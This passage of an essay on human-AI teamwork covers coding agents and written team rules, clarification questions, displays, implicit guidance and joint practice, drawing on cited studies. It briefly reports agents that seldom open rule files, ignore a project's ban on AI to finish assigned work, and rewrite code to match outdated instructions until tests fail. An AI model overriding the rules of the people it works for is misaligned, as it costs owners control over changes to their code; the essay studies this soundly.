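Part of the problem was that the agents seldom looked for the rules. They opened the file with the relevant rule in only 12 of 347 unaided runs, not counting the instruction file that loads automatically. But quoting the ban on AI in that instruction file hardly helped. To follow the ban, the agents would have had to leave their assigned task undone.

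A rule about speaking to the owner first also requires an agent to hold back, so these results are discouraging for the team in the example. They are not conclusive, since each agent had only nine or ten runs in which it should have left a step to a person, and newer models exist. An agent might also follow a rule from its own team more reliably than one from an outside project.

The team could instead have software block any change to the module until the owner approves it. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a system that turned written rules into checks outside the model. Compliance was 88.3 per cent with these checks and 67.0 per cent when the rules were only in the prompt. But automatic checks can be stricter than the habits they replace, and this one would also delay the repair at three in the morning.

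### Asking first and speaking up

An agent that isn't sure whether the rule applies could ask, which makes up for its missing knowledge but takes someone's attention. Suppose a question takes five minutes of the owner's time, including getting back to work, and an unwelcome change takes two hours to undo. Asking is then worthwhile if there is more than about a 4 per cent chance (5 ÷ 120) that the owner would object. However, the agent has to estimate that chance without the tacit knowledge a colleague would use.

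Questions can also help the people who answer them. Lindley and colleagues studied a scientific team whose agent asked structured questions, one at a time, before starting an analysis. The team often answered them together, and on one question three people gave three different answers. This exposed a disagreement that the team might otherwise have discovered much later. But much of the discussion that followed such questions never entered the agent's files, so the agent could have the team's decision without the reasons for it.

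Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* that people may like a request for clarification less in the moment, even when it improves the work later. An agent trained on users' immediate ratings could therefore learn to ask too rarely.

An agent that offers help unasked comes closer to human anticipation, but it needs good timing. Klein and colleagues describe the usual engineering solution, an alarm that sounds when some measurement crosses a threshold. Because the threshold stays the same whatever the situation, the alarm tends to sound too early and too often, or too late. Language models can use much more information about the situation, but the co-authors in Lehmann's study still ignored most of the agents' unsolicited comments.

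### Showing what the machine is doing

A display can replace some of what people learn by watching a colleague work. Klein and colleagues give an example from aviation, in which ice on the wings makes the lift uneven. The automatic controls can compensate without the crew noticing, until the controls near their limit. The crew then has to take over an aircraft they didn't know was in trouble. A human co-pilot who had to keep correcting the controls would probably have mentioned it.

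Displaying something doesn't ensure that anyone has noticed it. During an army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, a critical event appeared on a large shared display, but the brigade commander couldn't tell whether one member of his staff had seen it, so he called to make sure. An automatic acknowledgement would not have proved that the staff member had noticed the event, just as a speech model's well-timed "mm-hm" doesn't prove that it has understood.

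Evidence from current AI is limited. In Joshi and Yeh's study, co-authors found their partner's thinking much easier to follow when they could see the prompts. Pairs of coding agents also did better when they could see each other's code. But Chen and colleagues cite research in which explanations of an AI's behaviour did not reliably help people predict when it would fail, and sometimes led them to rely on it too much. Reading what an agent displays also takes time, and someone who checks every step gains little by delegating. In the module example, a single notice before the edit that named the module and its owner would be more useful than a complete log.

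### Guiding a partner without words

People also reveal their intentions by how they move. Nakahashi and Yamada (2021), in *Balancing Performance and Human Autonomy With Implicit Guidance Agent*, built an agent that does this on purpose. In their online game, a person and the agent had to trap one of two fleeing targets in a maze by approaching it from both sides. The agent could calculate which target was better, but people found this hard to judge. One version of the agent supported whatever the person seemed to be attempting, another pointed out the better target, and a third revealed the better target only through its own route.

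The third version chose its route by estimating what the person would infer from each move:

P(target | move) ∝ P(target) × P(move | target)

Suppose both targets seem equally likely at first. The shortest path suits either target, so if the agent takes it, the person still gives each target a probability of 50 per cent. Now suppose the agent would take the slightly longer upper path 80 per cent of the time when pursuing the upper target, but only 10 per cent of the time when pursuing the lower one. If it takes the upper path, the probability that it is pursuing the upper target rises to 89 per cent (0.8 ÷ 0.9). The longer path can be worth taking because it makes the agent's aim clearer.

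Nakahashi and Yamada recruited 100 people and excluded three who failed a check. The rest chose the better target more often when the agent guided them, either through its route or by pointing out the target, than when it only supported them. The two kinds of guidance did not differ significantly in this respect, but people felt more in control when the agent guided them through its route. However, there were only two targets and a few paths, so the agent's aim was easy to guess. Someone working with a coding agent may see only the finished change, too late for the agent's actions to guide them.

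An agent can also follow simple rules for keeping out of a partner's way. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, had people and agents catch moving targets for a joint score. One agent ignored what the person was doing, while the other four followed rules such as leaving alone a target that the person was already chasing. When people compared two agents they had played with, they chose the one that ignored them only 20 to 23 per cent of the time. They chose one of the more considerate agents 62 to 65 per cent of the time. With few targets on the screen, teams with the agent that ignored people had the highest average score, just ahead of teams with this considerate agent. Consideration therefore made an agent much more popular while lowering the team's score little or not at all.

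### Practising together

People who practise together learn one another's strengths and develop routines. The National Academies committee points out that teams need this kind of training, as do people who work with animals. Like Cooke and colleagues, it suggests that an AI could coach a team by example, and it cites research in which such coaching improved teamwork in simulated resuscitations. In the drone experiment, however, the pilot who set the example was a person following a script. These studies don't show how much people gain by practising with the AI they will later work with.

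Joint practice may help less with an AI than with a person. Klein and colleagues warn that a system that adapts to its user may become harder to predict, which could make the user more reluctant to adapt to it. An agent that keeps no record of the practice won't improve at all. When a developer replaces an agent's model, some of what people have learned about the agent may no longer apply. Training that disrupts a team's routines, like the training some drone crews received, might have longer-lasting benefits because it teaches people to recover when a partner does something unexpected.

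### What a team leaves out, and what it gains by writing

People can write down only what they notice. The retired surgical teams discovered how much they anticipated one another only when they saw themselves on video. The software team may likewise leave out the exceptions to its rule because everyone has always known them.

A team's written records can go out of date. Lindley and colleagues kept their goals, plans and meeting transcripts in a shared store that their agents could read. The written goals often stayed the same while the team's thinking changed. The store also held 186 transcripts, and the team found it hard to tell which material an agent was taking into account.

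An outdated instruction can be worse than none. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites an experiment by Xu and Wu in which coding agents followed an outdated instruction file in about 90 per cent of their choices unless the researchers added a one-sentence fix. OpenAI's Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

Klein and colleagues likewise thought that explicit procedures alone were unlikely to be enough, but they note that bureaucracies with high staff turnover use them to make up for a lack of shared experience. An agent that starts every session without memory of the last is an extreme case of turnover, so it needs written rules more than a long-serving colleague does.

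Written rules also have advantages over habits. A team can check whether anyone follows them, and Voria and colleagues turned most of the instructions whose effects are visible in code into automatic checks. New colleagues can read the same rules as the agent. Written rules are also easier to question and improve than unspoken habits. In the driving game, language models did better once researchers stated the principles behind good human play, which the players had never needed to put into words.

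A written rule can therefore be useful even if it is incomplete. The line about other people's modules would prevent many unwelcome changes even if none of its exceptions were written down, provided the agent obeys it and a person can overrule it in an emergency. It would be much less useful if the team expected the agent to work out the exceptions. Even a good rule depends on unwritten habits, as surgical checklists do.

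### Who does the work?

Writing down a team's habits usually takes someone who already knows them. Agents can generate instruction files, but in Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment, agents completed significantly fewer tasks with these files than with ones developers had written. Someone also has to keep the file current. In Lindley and colleagues' scientific team, people who passed an agent's code to a specialist in another field also had to explain why the agent had done the analysis that way, because the code didn't show it.

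The people who write rules for agents don't always benefit from them. In open-source projects, maintainers write the rules to protect their own time but still have to deal with contributions from agents that never opened them. Within a company, a senior developer might spend an afternoon listing the exceptions to the module rule so colleagues' agents stop breaking it. The developer gets some benefit when a newcomer reads the list and has fewer questions.

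Klein and colleagues' tenth challenge is for every team member to help limit the effort that coordination takes. They add that agents should adapt to people's needs instead of making people adapt to them. Whenever someone corrects an agent, it could take on some of this work by proposing a new line for the file. A person would still have to decide whether the correction reflected a team rule or one colleague's preference.
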